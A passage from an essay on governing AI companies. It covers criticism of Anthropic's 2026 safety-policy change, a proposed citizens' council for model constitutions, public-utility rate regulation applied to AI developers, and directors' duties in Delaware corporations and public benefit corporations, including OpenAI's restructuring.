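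*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' complaint about safety pledges includes Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to change its safety policy. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a given level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor describes the new policy as a more flexible set of responses without that trigger.

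When Anthropic made the change, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended it to *Time* magazine, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This second-best argument, which was also a problem for Heath's approach, has some force. Later in the year, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported that Anthropic had suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems, which fits its position that it would stop if others did. The word "quietly" in the statement also seems unfair, since Kaplan explained the February decision to *Time*. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors, and Anthropic already had competitors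 when it made the promise.

Investors still bought the shares the day after the statement. That is weak evidence about its long-term effect, because the pulp companies took years to respond to bad publicity and because engineers who can choose their employer may care more about Anthropic's reputation than shareholders do.

The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. A developer that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise. This kind of pressure will teach companies to promise less if critics punish broken promises much more than the absence of any. But if breaking a promise had no consequences, the public would have no reason to believe the next one. Critics could reduce the incentive to promise less by publishing the same comparison for every developer, as British Columbia did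 with its mills.

### A citizens' council for model constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants to give the scattered public a body that can act for it. Developers such as Anthropic write a "constitution" for their models, which sets out the values and rules they train the models to follow. Frazier objects that a few private companies write these documents without any formal democratic oversight. He doubts that Congress could do it better, because many Americans would reject whatever it decided.

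One proposal would create a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the submissions for serious gaps and study how models trained on them behave. Companies could ignore the result, but the government would buy only models trained on one of the three.

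Random selection has an advantage over the usual kinds of consultation because companies can't choose whom to listen to, and members don't need to win elections or raise money. Frazier points out that Facebook once let its users vote on its policies and stopped because so few voted, whereas a council of 100 doesn't depend on turnout. But a council of that size is small enough that, in a simple lottery, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of getting no seat. Selecting members to match the population can correct this for characteristics such as age and region, but not for every characteristic that might matter.

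The purchasing rule puts less pressure on developers than it seems to. Suppose federal contracts earn a developer $2 billion a year, and training all its models on an approved constitution would cost it $3 billion in other sales. If a separate version for the government costs $500 million, the developer will make one and sell its usual model to everyone else. Frazier expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would make separate versions less attractive to developers. That may happen with hospitals or banks, but he says companies would remain free to sell models trained on other standards.

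The Council might not change much even for the government's own models. Companies could submit their existing constitutions, and a company whose document was listed could carry on as before. People from government and industry would also prepare the members' training. A good constitution doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model, so somebody would have to test whether each model follows the text, and they would face the same problems of hidden information that METR did.

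A constitution covers how a model behaves and leaves out most of what people object to, such as how fast a company develops more capable models, how long it tests them and where it puts its data centres. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast would get no say over its speed. Frazier admits his plan may have fatal flaws in its details, and he warns against public participation that is only for show.

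Frazier's proposal requires the Council to approve three constitutions, so members who thought none of the submissions was good enough would have no way to reject them all. A town has power to bargain over a mine because it can turn the mine down altogether. Frazier could give the Council a similar right to reject every submission, with the government buying no new models until companies submitted better constitutions. Federal agencies would then press the Council to approve something, but companies would have a reason to find out what its members wanted.

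## Public utility regulation

Most households can't do without electricity, and usually a single company owns the wires in their street, so they gain nothing by threatening to refuse its service. Utility law instead gives them enforceable rights, while letting the company stay privately owned and work for its shareholders.

### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

The American doctrine began with Chicago's grain warehouses. In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through them on its way east. Nine firms controlled all fourteen warehouses, and every January they published the prices they had agreed on. In 1871 Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and required the warehouses to get a licence. The firm Munn & Scott charged more and had no licence, so a court fined it $100. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court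 upheld the law.

The Court took its principle from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. Hale wrote that the owner of a public ferry must keep the boat in good order and take only a reasonable toll, and that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. The Court described this almost as an agreement, in which an owner who puts property to a public use in effect grants the public an interest in it. But Munn & Scott had built their warehouse nine years before the law, regarded it as an ordinary private business, and had not knowingly granted the public any interest in it.

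In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court largely gave up the idea of a grant. New York had set the shop price of milk at nine cents a quart to protect dairy farmers, and a grocer had sold it for less. The Court agreed with the grocer that the dairy industry was neither a public utility nor a monopoly, but upheld the price. It said the "grant" in *Munn* meant only that people who enter a business in need of regulation must expect regulation. There is no closed list of such businesses, and a state may regulate any aspect of a business, including its prices, if the rules are reasonable and not arbitrary or discriminatory.

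A legislature therefore doesn't need a contract between the public and an AI developer, or a promise like OpenAI's, before it regulates the developer. But if a milk shop can be "affected with a public interest", the phrase fits almost any business, which is also the weakness of Arrow's broad definition of agency. It permits legislators to regulate AI companies. Whether they should treat these companies as utilities depends on what the service is like.

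A utility in the full sense usually has four duties:

- It must serve everyone in its area who asks and can pay.
- It must not discriminate between similar customers. The Chicago warehouses had to publish their rates and charge everyone the same.
- Its rates must be reasonable.
- It must not withdraw the service without permission. This duty is newer, since the *Munn* decision let owners escape control by closing the business. Later statutes took that freedom away from many utilities. American railroads, for example, have needed federal approval to abandon a line since 1920.

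In return, the state often protects the utility from competition. In *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, Ellis (2025) calls this exchange a social contract. Private monopolies deliver about 70% of America's electricity and 95% of its natural gas, and they agree to serve everyone at regulated rates. The contract is a metaphor, because no customer signed it and legislators can change its terms.

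A public utility's duties put the public somewhere between a neighbour and a principal. A neighbour can only object to harm, whereas a utility's customers can demand service. But customers can't appoint or instruct the managers, and the profit goes to the shareholders. The duties also do little for people who are not customers and don't want to be.

### How a regulator sets rates

To set reasonable rates, a regulator first decides how much money the company should take in over a year. The usual formula is:

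revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × capital base

Operating cost covers wages, fuel and everything else the company uses up during the year. Depreciation spreads the price of long-lived equipment over the years it lasts. The capital base is the value of the company's equipment minus the depreciation already charged. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders for the money they have invested in that base. Jamison's *Rate of Return* also adds taxes, which the following example leaves out.

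Suppose a water company has operating costs of $20 million, depreciation of $10 million and a capital base of $100 million, on which the regulator allows a 9% return. The company may then collect $20 million + $10 million + $9 million = $39 million. If it sells 13 million units of water, the price is $3 a unit.

The allowed return is hard to get right. If investors would be satisfied with 7%, the company makes $2 million a year more than it needs to attract their money. It also makes an extra 2% on any equipment it adds, so it has a reason to buy too much equipment. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962.

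Suppose the water company buys $50 million of automatic equipment that lasts ten years and saves $6 million a year in wages. In the first year the equipment costs $8.5 million, with $5 million in depreciation and $3.5 million for capital at 7%. A company in a competitive market would not buy it, because it costs more than it saves. The regulated company may now collect 14 + 15 + 13.5 = $42.5 million. Its customers pay $3.5 million more than before, of which $2.5 million is waste and $1 million is extra profit for the shareholders.

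Regulators have two tests to prevent this. An investment must be prudent, meaning reasonable in view of its cost, and it must be "used and useful". Assets that fail the second test are excluded from the capital base (Wyoming Legislature, 2023). Jamison gives the example of a company with too many power lines into one neighbourhood. All of them may carry electricity, but the regulator can leave some out of the capital base because customers don't need them. To apply these tests, the regulator has to know nearly as much about the business as its managers do, which is the hidden-information problem in models that treat a regulator as the principal.

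Economists long regarded the evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect as weak. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) tested for it using four decades of rate decisions for all the major American electricity and gas utilities. The paper estimated that regulators had allowed shareholders between one and five percentage points more than the cost of their capital, and that when this gap grew by one point, a utility's capital assets grew by 3–4%. The paper compared the same utilities over time, so permanent differences between them can't explain the result, but a regulator that became friendlier to a utility might have approved both higher returns and more construction.

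By one estimate, the excess cost to consumers is about $7 billion a year. Most of it comes directly from overly generous returns on capital that utilities already had, and relatively little from unnecessary equipment.

### What the formula would reward in an AI company

Frontier developers spend enormous sums on computing, so both mistakes could be very expensive. Suppose a regulated developer can rent the computing power it needs for $22 billion a year, or buy the same chips for $100 billion and use them for five years. Renting costs $110 billion over the five years. Buying costs $121 billion, because the company also has to pay 7% a year on the part of the price it hasn't yet recovered. But rent is an operating cost, which earns no return, while the formula lets the company collect $127 billion for chips it owns. The company would therefore buy, and customers would pay $17 billion more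 than if it had rented.

The same incentive would encourage developers to build bigger data centres and, if the regulator counted training costs as capital, to train bigger models. This is a problem for people who support utility regulation because they think AI companies are moving too fast.

The "used and useful" test could do more direct harm. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion training a model and its testers find it too dangerous to release. Nobody uses the model, so a strict regulator would leave it out of the capital base, and shareholders would lose the $5 billion. Releasing it would let the company recover the money with a return. A sensible regulator would make an exception for models that a developer had good reason to build and to withhold. There is some precedent, since American regulators have sometimes let utilities recover part of the cost of abandoned nuclear plants.

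Rate regulation also has a safety advantage. In a competitive market, a developer that spends an extra $1 billion on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A protected monopoly can add the $1 billion to its operating costs and recover it from its customers if the regulator approves. It also has less reason to hurry. This would solve the second-best problem in Heath's approach. But the state would have to keep out every serious competitor, including foreign ones, and leave one company in control of the most capable models.

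### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Sam Altman has said that he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. His remark describes how people might use AI and doesn't commit OpenAI to regulated prices. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Vanderbilt University law professor Sitaraman (2026) quotes the remark and notes that the idea of AI as a utility has become increasingly common. Sitaraman asks which parts of the AI industry need regulation and which tools of utility law suit each part.

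*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate the lower layers. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI processors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. A company that controls a lower layer can overcharge the businesses above it or favour its own products over theirs. Antitrust cases can take years and deal with one abuse at a time, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply in advance.

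Narechania and Sitaraman recommend several tools besides rate regulation. One is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they couldn't favour their own freight. A similar rule for AI could stop a cloud provider from also developing models. Google rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that providers should charge all customers the same published prices, and that customers should be able to switch easily between providers. Separation is the simplest of these rules to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

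*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a 2025 essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with the concerns that models might help novices create biological threats and that AI could eliminate jobs. It calls for a public jobs programme as well as utility regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, address only market concentration and its harms. "Public utility regulation" can therefore refer to a plan to prevent overcharging or a plan to prevent disasters, and a regulator would need very different staff for each.

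Bryson's *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (framing note from May 2026) proposes an international version of public utility regulation. Electricity and telephone companies were mostly national, so national regulators could control them. Bryson sees large technology companies as transnational utilities and wants treaties to govern them. Member governments would receive a share of the companies' money in return for the infrastructure, education and data they supplied, and could penalise companies that broke the rules. No single country could veto a decision. Bryson suggests that decisions require something like the agreement of governments representing 70% of the population covered.

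Only this one of the three proposals would do much for the person in Kenya whom American regulation leaves out. It also faces the greatest obstacle, because the leading developers are American and the United States could stay outside the treaty. The members would then have to rely on controlling access to their own markets, which might be enough to collect taxes but not much more.

### The natural monopoly test

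Economists usually justify rate regulation by appealing to natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the standard example, because a second set of pipes would nearly double the cost without delivering more water.

AI models also have high fixed costs, and in 2022 Narechania argued that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly. Suppose developing a leading model costs $10 billion and answering all the public's questions for a year costs another $10 billion, however many companies share the work. One company could serve everyone for $20 billion, while three competing companies, each developing its own model, would spend $40 billion in total.

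But answering questions takes a lot of computing power. If answering them costs $100 billion instead of $10 billion, one company would spend $110 billion and three would spend $130 billion. One company is still cheaper, so the market passes the test, but duplication adds only 18% to the total cost. If competition led the three companies to cut the cost of answering by a quarter, they would spend $105 billion in total, and the monopoly would no longer be cheaper. The test compares costs at one moment and leaves out what companies learn by competing.

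The AI market in late 2026 does not much resemble a natural monopoly such as water supply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of similar capability and replace them every few months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind and often much cheaper to use. Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched or beaten American models with a fraction of the resources. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) finds that foundation models are starting to become commodities and that competition and open models are reducing the profit on them.

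Mobile phone networks show that an industry with high fixed costs can support several rivals. Lawrence points out in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that three large American networks cover much of the same territory with separate equipment. He believes competition between them, more than any rule requiring them to share facilities, has led to regular upgrades. Lawrence was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division when he wrote this in 2024.

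Narechania and Sitaraman rightly respond that open models still run on somebody's chips, usually in somebody's cloud. A cloud provider can give its own model better terms or build it into software that customers already use. Brookings expects the profits to move to applications, where a business that has built its work around one company's product will find it hard to switch. These arguments support open-access rules for chips and cloud computing, and perhaps rules that make switching easier, but they don't show that a commission should set chatbot prices.

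Even if AI is an essential service, the case for utility duties is stronger where customers can't switch developers quickly. Bread is essential, and American cities once regulated its price, but bakeries don't need a rate commission today because customers can go to another bakery. A hospital may come to depend on AI without depending on OpenAI in particular. If it can't switch quickly, a rule that developers must give a year's notice before they retire a model would help, and nobody would have to calculate a capital base.

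This could change if, for example, a company's AI sped up its own research so much that other developers could not catch up. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this could happen. Legislators could prepare by passing a law that imposes utility duties only on a developer that gains a lasting lead. They would have to pass it before the lead appeared, because the company would be much harder to regulate afterwards.

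### Catastrophic harm

Utility law developed mainly to keep monopolies from overcharging people or refusing to serve them. A dangerous model can be cheap and open to everybody, and low prices could add to the risk by increasing its use. A rate commission that protected subscribers from overcharging might do nothing for a town whose hospital lost its records in an AI-assisted attack.

Defenders of utility regulation can reply that the state regulates utilities for safety too. The Illinois law went beyond prices by requiring warehouses to post a $10,000 bond and allowing a court to revoke the licence of a firm that broke the rules. The state constitution made the warehouses file weekly statements under oath and let grain owners inspect the records of their grain. Similar powers over an AI developer would help with hidden information.

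Specialised agencies often handle the most serious dangers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American nuclear plants, while state commissions decide what customers pay for the electricity. AI safety would probably need the same division, because accountants who judge the price of a data centre lack the expertise to judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. A separate agency could license models for safety whether or not AI companies are utilities. The 2026 US framework for government access to models before release, for instance, doesn't depend on utility status.

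Brookings argues that open access has to come before safety oversight, since nobody can audit a system they can't see or test. This conflates customers' access with inspectors' access. METR examined Anthropic's internal data without any rule giving the public equal access, and a regulator could inspect a new model before any customer uses it. For the most dangerous models, inspection should come before open access.

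### Dangerous customers

A duty to serve everyone seems to conflict with refusing dangerous requests. An electricity company doesn't ask what its customers plan to do with the power. An AI company that did the same would have to help a customer who wanted to attack a bank.

No serious proposal would require AI developers to serve everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman want open access "with limited exceptions", and Brookings makes it subject to national security and safety protections. Utilities have always been able to refuse service in some cases. An electricity company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring, and regulators let companies treat different kinds of customers differently if there is a good reason. A developer could likewise let vetted security researchers use a model that finds flaws in software while refusing it to everyone else, if it applied the same published criteria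 to every applicant.

Lawrence also observes that America's mobile networks answer thousands of law enforcement requests a day, so competition and many points of access don't rule out effective security. But he accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because a telephone network only carries what people say, while a model produces the answer. An AI company is therefore much closer to any resulting harm and needs more freedom to refuse than a telephone company.

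The harder problem is deciding who controls the exceptions. If the developer does, it can call a rival's application unsafe and cut it off. If a regulator has to approve every refusal, a criminal who discovers a new way to misuse the model may be able to keep using it until approval arrives. A reasonable compromise would let the developer refuse service immediately but require it to justify the refusal within, say, 30 days and compensate customers it had excluded unfairly. The ban on withdrawing a service would need the same exception, so that a developer could shut down a model as soon as it discovered a serious danger and justify the decision afterward.

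### Capture

Regulated companies often gain influence over their regulators, which political scientists call regulatory capture. *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an editorial in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run American airlines. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major airline for the main routes. Regulated prices can also favour producers, as in the *Nebbia* case, where New York had set the price of milk to stop shops from selling it too cheaply.

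Dunkle Werner and Jarvis describe several weaknesses in utility regulation that companies can exploit. Commissions often lack money and financial expertise, and staff move between the commissions and the industry. Regulators tend to approve returns in round numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. Utilities wait longer to open a new rate case when the existing return suits them, so rates rise quickly when capital becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper. AI companies would have even more money to spend on lawyers and experts, and could offer a commission's best staff far higher salaries.

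An AI commission might protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from new competitors in the name of safety. Bryson says that treaties should allow no regulatory capture, and the rule against vetoes would make it harder for a company to get its way by capturing one government. But Bryson also wants companies to help shape the laws that govern them, which gives them an early chance to capture regulators.

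Capture is a reason to prefer rules that leave less to the regulator's judgment, but not a reason to do without a regulator, since companies can influence legislators and courts too. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis discuss a formula that would adjust a utility's allowed return automatically, and find that regulators tend to approve lower returns when the parties argue a case to the end instead of settling. Structural separation also leaves less to negotiate. It is harder to limit judgment in safety rules, because someone has to decide whether a new kind of model is dangerous, and the people best qualified to decide often work for the companies or hope to.

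### Public ownership

Public ownership goes a step beyond utility regulation and is fairly common in the electricity industry. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that about a quarter of American utility customers get service from a municipal or cooperative utility.

The mildest version is a public option, in which the state offers a service alongside private companies. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud that would give researchers and small companies cheap computing power, and note that Japan was building a supercomputer partly for this purpose. They also suggest cooperatives, whose users own the company and share its profits. Both proposals could weaken the power of the large cloud providers, but they would not give the public any control over the models that private developers release.

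*AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) presents US Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal to require federal charters for AI companies. The proposal would not change who owns the companies, although it sounds like a step towards public control. It resembles the special charters of the early United States, and AI developers would no longer have the same kind of charter as ordinary businesses such as hairdressers.

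Nationalisation would go much further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. If the government owned a developer, it could appoint, instruct and dismiss the managers and keep the profits. The state would then be the developer's principal even under the strict definitions, and Friedman could no longer object that nobody had chosen these executives through a political process.

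Nationalizing AI developers would be expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone, at its value after the first day of trading, would cost roughly a third of the government's annual revenue. The government would also be both owner and safety regulator, which would give it a reason to overlook problems in a model that its own army or tax office wanted to use. Monitoring the officials who ran the company would be as hard for voters as monitoring its directors is now, and secrecy laws could make it harder. A government that controlled the most capable models might also become harder to vote out.

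## What directors owe shareholders and the public in law

Unless the government takes over the AI companies, private boards of directors will keep running them, and corporate law determines whom those boards must serve. Friedman and Jensen both held that boards must serve the shareholders. That is close to correct for Google and Meta. It is only partly correct for Anthropic and OpenAI because of the legal form they have chosen, although shareholders are still almost the only private parties who can sue the directors.

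### An ordinary Delaware company

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts have developed the leading body of rules on directors' duties. A director owes the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting other interests first. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for the shareholders and may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end" (quoted in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

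Even so, shareholders are not the directors' principals in the strict legal sense. They elect the board but can't tell it what to do, because Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's business. By default, a majority shareholder who dislikes a planned release can't veto it and has to replace the directors. Shareholders and the public therefore both fail the Restatement's test for a principal, but shareholders can replace the directors and sue them for breaking their duty, and the public can't.

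Many members of the public own shares through a pension or an index fund. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, relied on this fact when he sued to make Meta's directors consider the harm the company does to others. He argued that a typical Meta shareholder also owns shares in the rest of the economy. Suppose a decision adds $1 billion to Meta's value and takes $3 billion off the value of other companies. An investor who owns 0.01% of every company gains $100,000 on Meta and loses $300,000 on the others. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. It held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company and don't have to protect the shareholders' other investments.

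The best known case on putting shareholders second is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). It concerned craigslist, a classified advertising site that hardly tried to make money and let people post most advertisements for free. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company, and eBay, which had started a competing site, owned about 28%. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", which would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said the pill protected craigslist's culture of community service. The Court of Chancery struck down the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't use one to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

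The court did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. eBay hadn't challenged them, and a company can always defend a free service as a way to attract users. The decision therefore does more to discourage directors from announcing that shareholders come second than to limit what directors can do for other people.

### How directors can justify safety spending

Under the business judgment rule, courts won't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed they were acting for the company. A shareholder who objects must show either bad faith or waste, and waste means a decision so irrational that no sensible businessperson would make it.

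An Illinois court took the same approach in 1968 to the Chicago Cubs, whose president refused to install lights for night baseball. A shareholder complained that the team was losing money because, unlike its rivals, it didn't play home games at night. The president allegedly thought that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. The court declined to overrule the decision and remarked that a declining neighbourhood might also hurt the club in the long run.

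Suppose an AI company's board approves $1 billion a year for extra safety tests. The directors believe the tests cut the annual chance of a serious accident from 5% to 2%, and that an accident would cost the company $40 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The tests save the company $1.2 billion a year on average, which makes them a good investment for shareholders. If an accident would cost only $20 billion, the saving falls to $600 million and the tests no longer pay for themselves. But the directors can add that a good safety record helps with recruitment and relations with regulators, and a court is very unlikely to review their calculations.

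Directors can't openly count harm to outsiders for its own sake. If the accident would also do $500 billion of damage that the company would never have to pay for, an ordinary board can consider that damage only insofar as it affects the company. Directors who recorded the harm to outsiders in the minutes as their real reason would be in a similar position to Newmark and Buckmaster.

The business judgment rule also protects directors who spend too little on safety, with one main exception for boards that make no effort to monitor it. In 2015, ice cream made by the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors to proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that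 never asked about the risks of its models could face the same claim. But the shareholder was suing on Blue Bell's behalf, so any damages would go to the company rather than the victims' families. Directors who have a monitoring system and use it badly are also much harder to sue than directors who have none.

### Whether shareholders would sue

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited directors' duties to shareholders as a reason for avoiding the ordinary corporate form. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, considers this concern largely overstated. Directors can usually argue that unsafe AI is bad for business, and the business judgment rule makes that argument hard to defeat. Some scholars believe the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is unenforceable unless directors openly admit ignoring it.

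Weiss adds two reasons specific to startups. A startup can ask investors to promise not to sue over certain decisions. Delaware courts have enforced such promises when they were narrow and reasonable, but not to shield intentional breaches. Venture capitalists also rarely sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them the chance to invest in the next promising company. When startup investors do sue, it is typically over a financing round or a sale, and hardly ever over a product.

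Investors' concern for their reputation no longer protects Anthropic much from lawsuits, because anyone can now buy its shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026). A hedge fund, or a law firm that represents small shareholders, doesn't need a founder's goodwill. Anthropic's directors can expect more suits than before, even if they win nearly all of them.

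A stock market listing also makes it riskier to break promises about safety. Weiss points out that managers who mislead investors about how they weigh safety against profit may be committing securities fraud, whatever the company's legal form. But the plaintiffs would be investors who had lost money, and a person harmed by the company's AI model would need a different claim.

An ordinary company could go further by contract. Delaware now allows a company to promise a shareholder that it will get approval from another person or body before taking specified actions. A developer could use this to give an outside safety panel a veto over releases. But the shareholder who received the promise could normally agree to cancel it.

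If Weiss is right, directors of ordinary companies who neglect safety can't blame corporate law. They mostly have the discretion already, as did the directors in Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita's study of company sales, but they lack a reason to use it.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under § 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Reducing a harm counts as a benefit, so a company could name the prevention of AI accidents. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the named benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

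Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Even without this purpose, if a hospital in Kenya lost its records in an attack using Anthropic's model, its patients and staff would be among the people whose interests count. The hospital wouldn't have to be a customer, and the statute doesn't limit the balance to Americans.

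But § 365(b) removes much of the protection that § 365(a) seems to offer. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The board must weigh the hospital's interests, yet the hospital has no claim under the statute if the board ignores them.

§ 365(b) also protects directors from their shareholders. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under § 365(c), owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision. The subsection also makes damages hard to collect. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests by a director without a conflict doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, and companies can and usually do exempt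 directors from paying damages for lesser failures.

The Court of Chancery gave its first written ruling on these duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student lender organised as a PBC, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a deal that let two existing lenders increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and some shareholders sued. Under the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors selling control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that this rule doesn't apply to a PBC, because its directors must balance three interests rather than pursue only one. It dismissed the suit under § 365(b) because the shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for better offers, not how it had balanced the three interests.

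Unlike the board of an ordinary company, a PBC's board can reject the higher of two bids because that bidder would probably abandon the company's safety work. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a board acting rationally, with good information and no conflicts of interest, should have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at a law firm that represents Anthropic, but the wording of the statute supports their conclusion. The same flexibility would protect a board that properly discussed the public benefit and then sold to the higher bidder anyway. Jensen's complaint about managers with several objectives and no agreed weights applies almost exactly to the PBC.

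The reporting requirement does little to limit this freedom. Under § 366, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about the company's progress, and an overall assessment. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it, unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

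Section 367 requires that plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, 2% would be about $35 billion at its value after the first day of trading, so the $2 million threshold applies. At the closing price on 20 November, that threshold was about 22,500 shares. OpenAI is not listed, so plaintiffs would need 2%, which is $25 billion worth of shares at its valuation target. Only a few large investors, or many employees acting together, could reach that.

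Weiss notes that no Delaware suit has been reported in which shareholders tried to enforce a PBC's mission. Anthropic's listing makes one more likely, since a foundation worried about AI could afford the $2 million of stock needed to sue. To get past § 365(b), the foundation would have to show more than a poor decision, for example that the directors had not informed themselves or had a conflict of interest.

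A public benefit corporation can also give up that status fairly easily. Delaware dropped its two-thirds vote requirement in 2020, so the board and a majority of the voting shares can normally convert the company into an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk's xAI, formerly a Nevada benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024.

Anthropic has acknowledged the main weakness of the public benefit corporation, which is that it frees directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

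### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and left its nonprofit foundation in control (Fortune, 2025). It had initially proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans for more than a year before issuing a "Statement of No Objection". Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists her aims as keeping profit from diluting the safety mission, keeping the nonprofit in control and making sure that it was treated fairly in the exchange.

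The terms give the foundation more power than an ordinary shareholder has:

- The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the development of OpenAI's technology and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
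- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, must not sit on the PBC's board. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* adds that OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in its governance.

The rule about safety questions matters most for directors' duties because it replaces the three-way balance with a single objective. Jensen also wanted a single objective, but this one isn't profit. The rule leaves room to dispute which questions count as safety questions, especially when the board chooses a release date.

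The foundation is one of several parties that can enforce these arrangements. It can dismiss the PBC's directors, and its stake of about a quarter of the company is large enough for it to sue them under § 367. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the foundation's control illusory, because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

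The attorneys general are more independent. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous to identify, so American law generally relies on the state's attorney general to enforce its purpose. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California".

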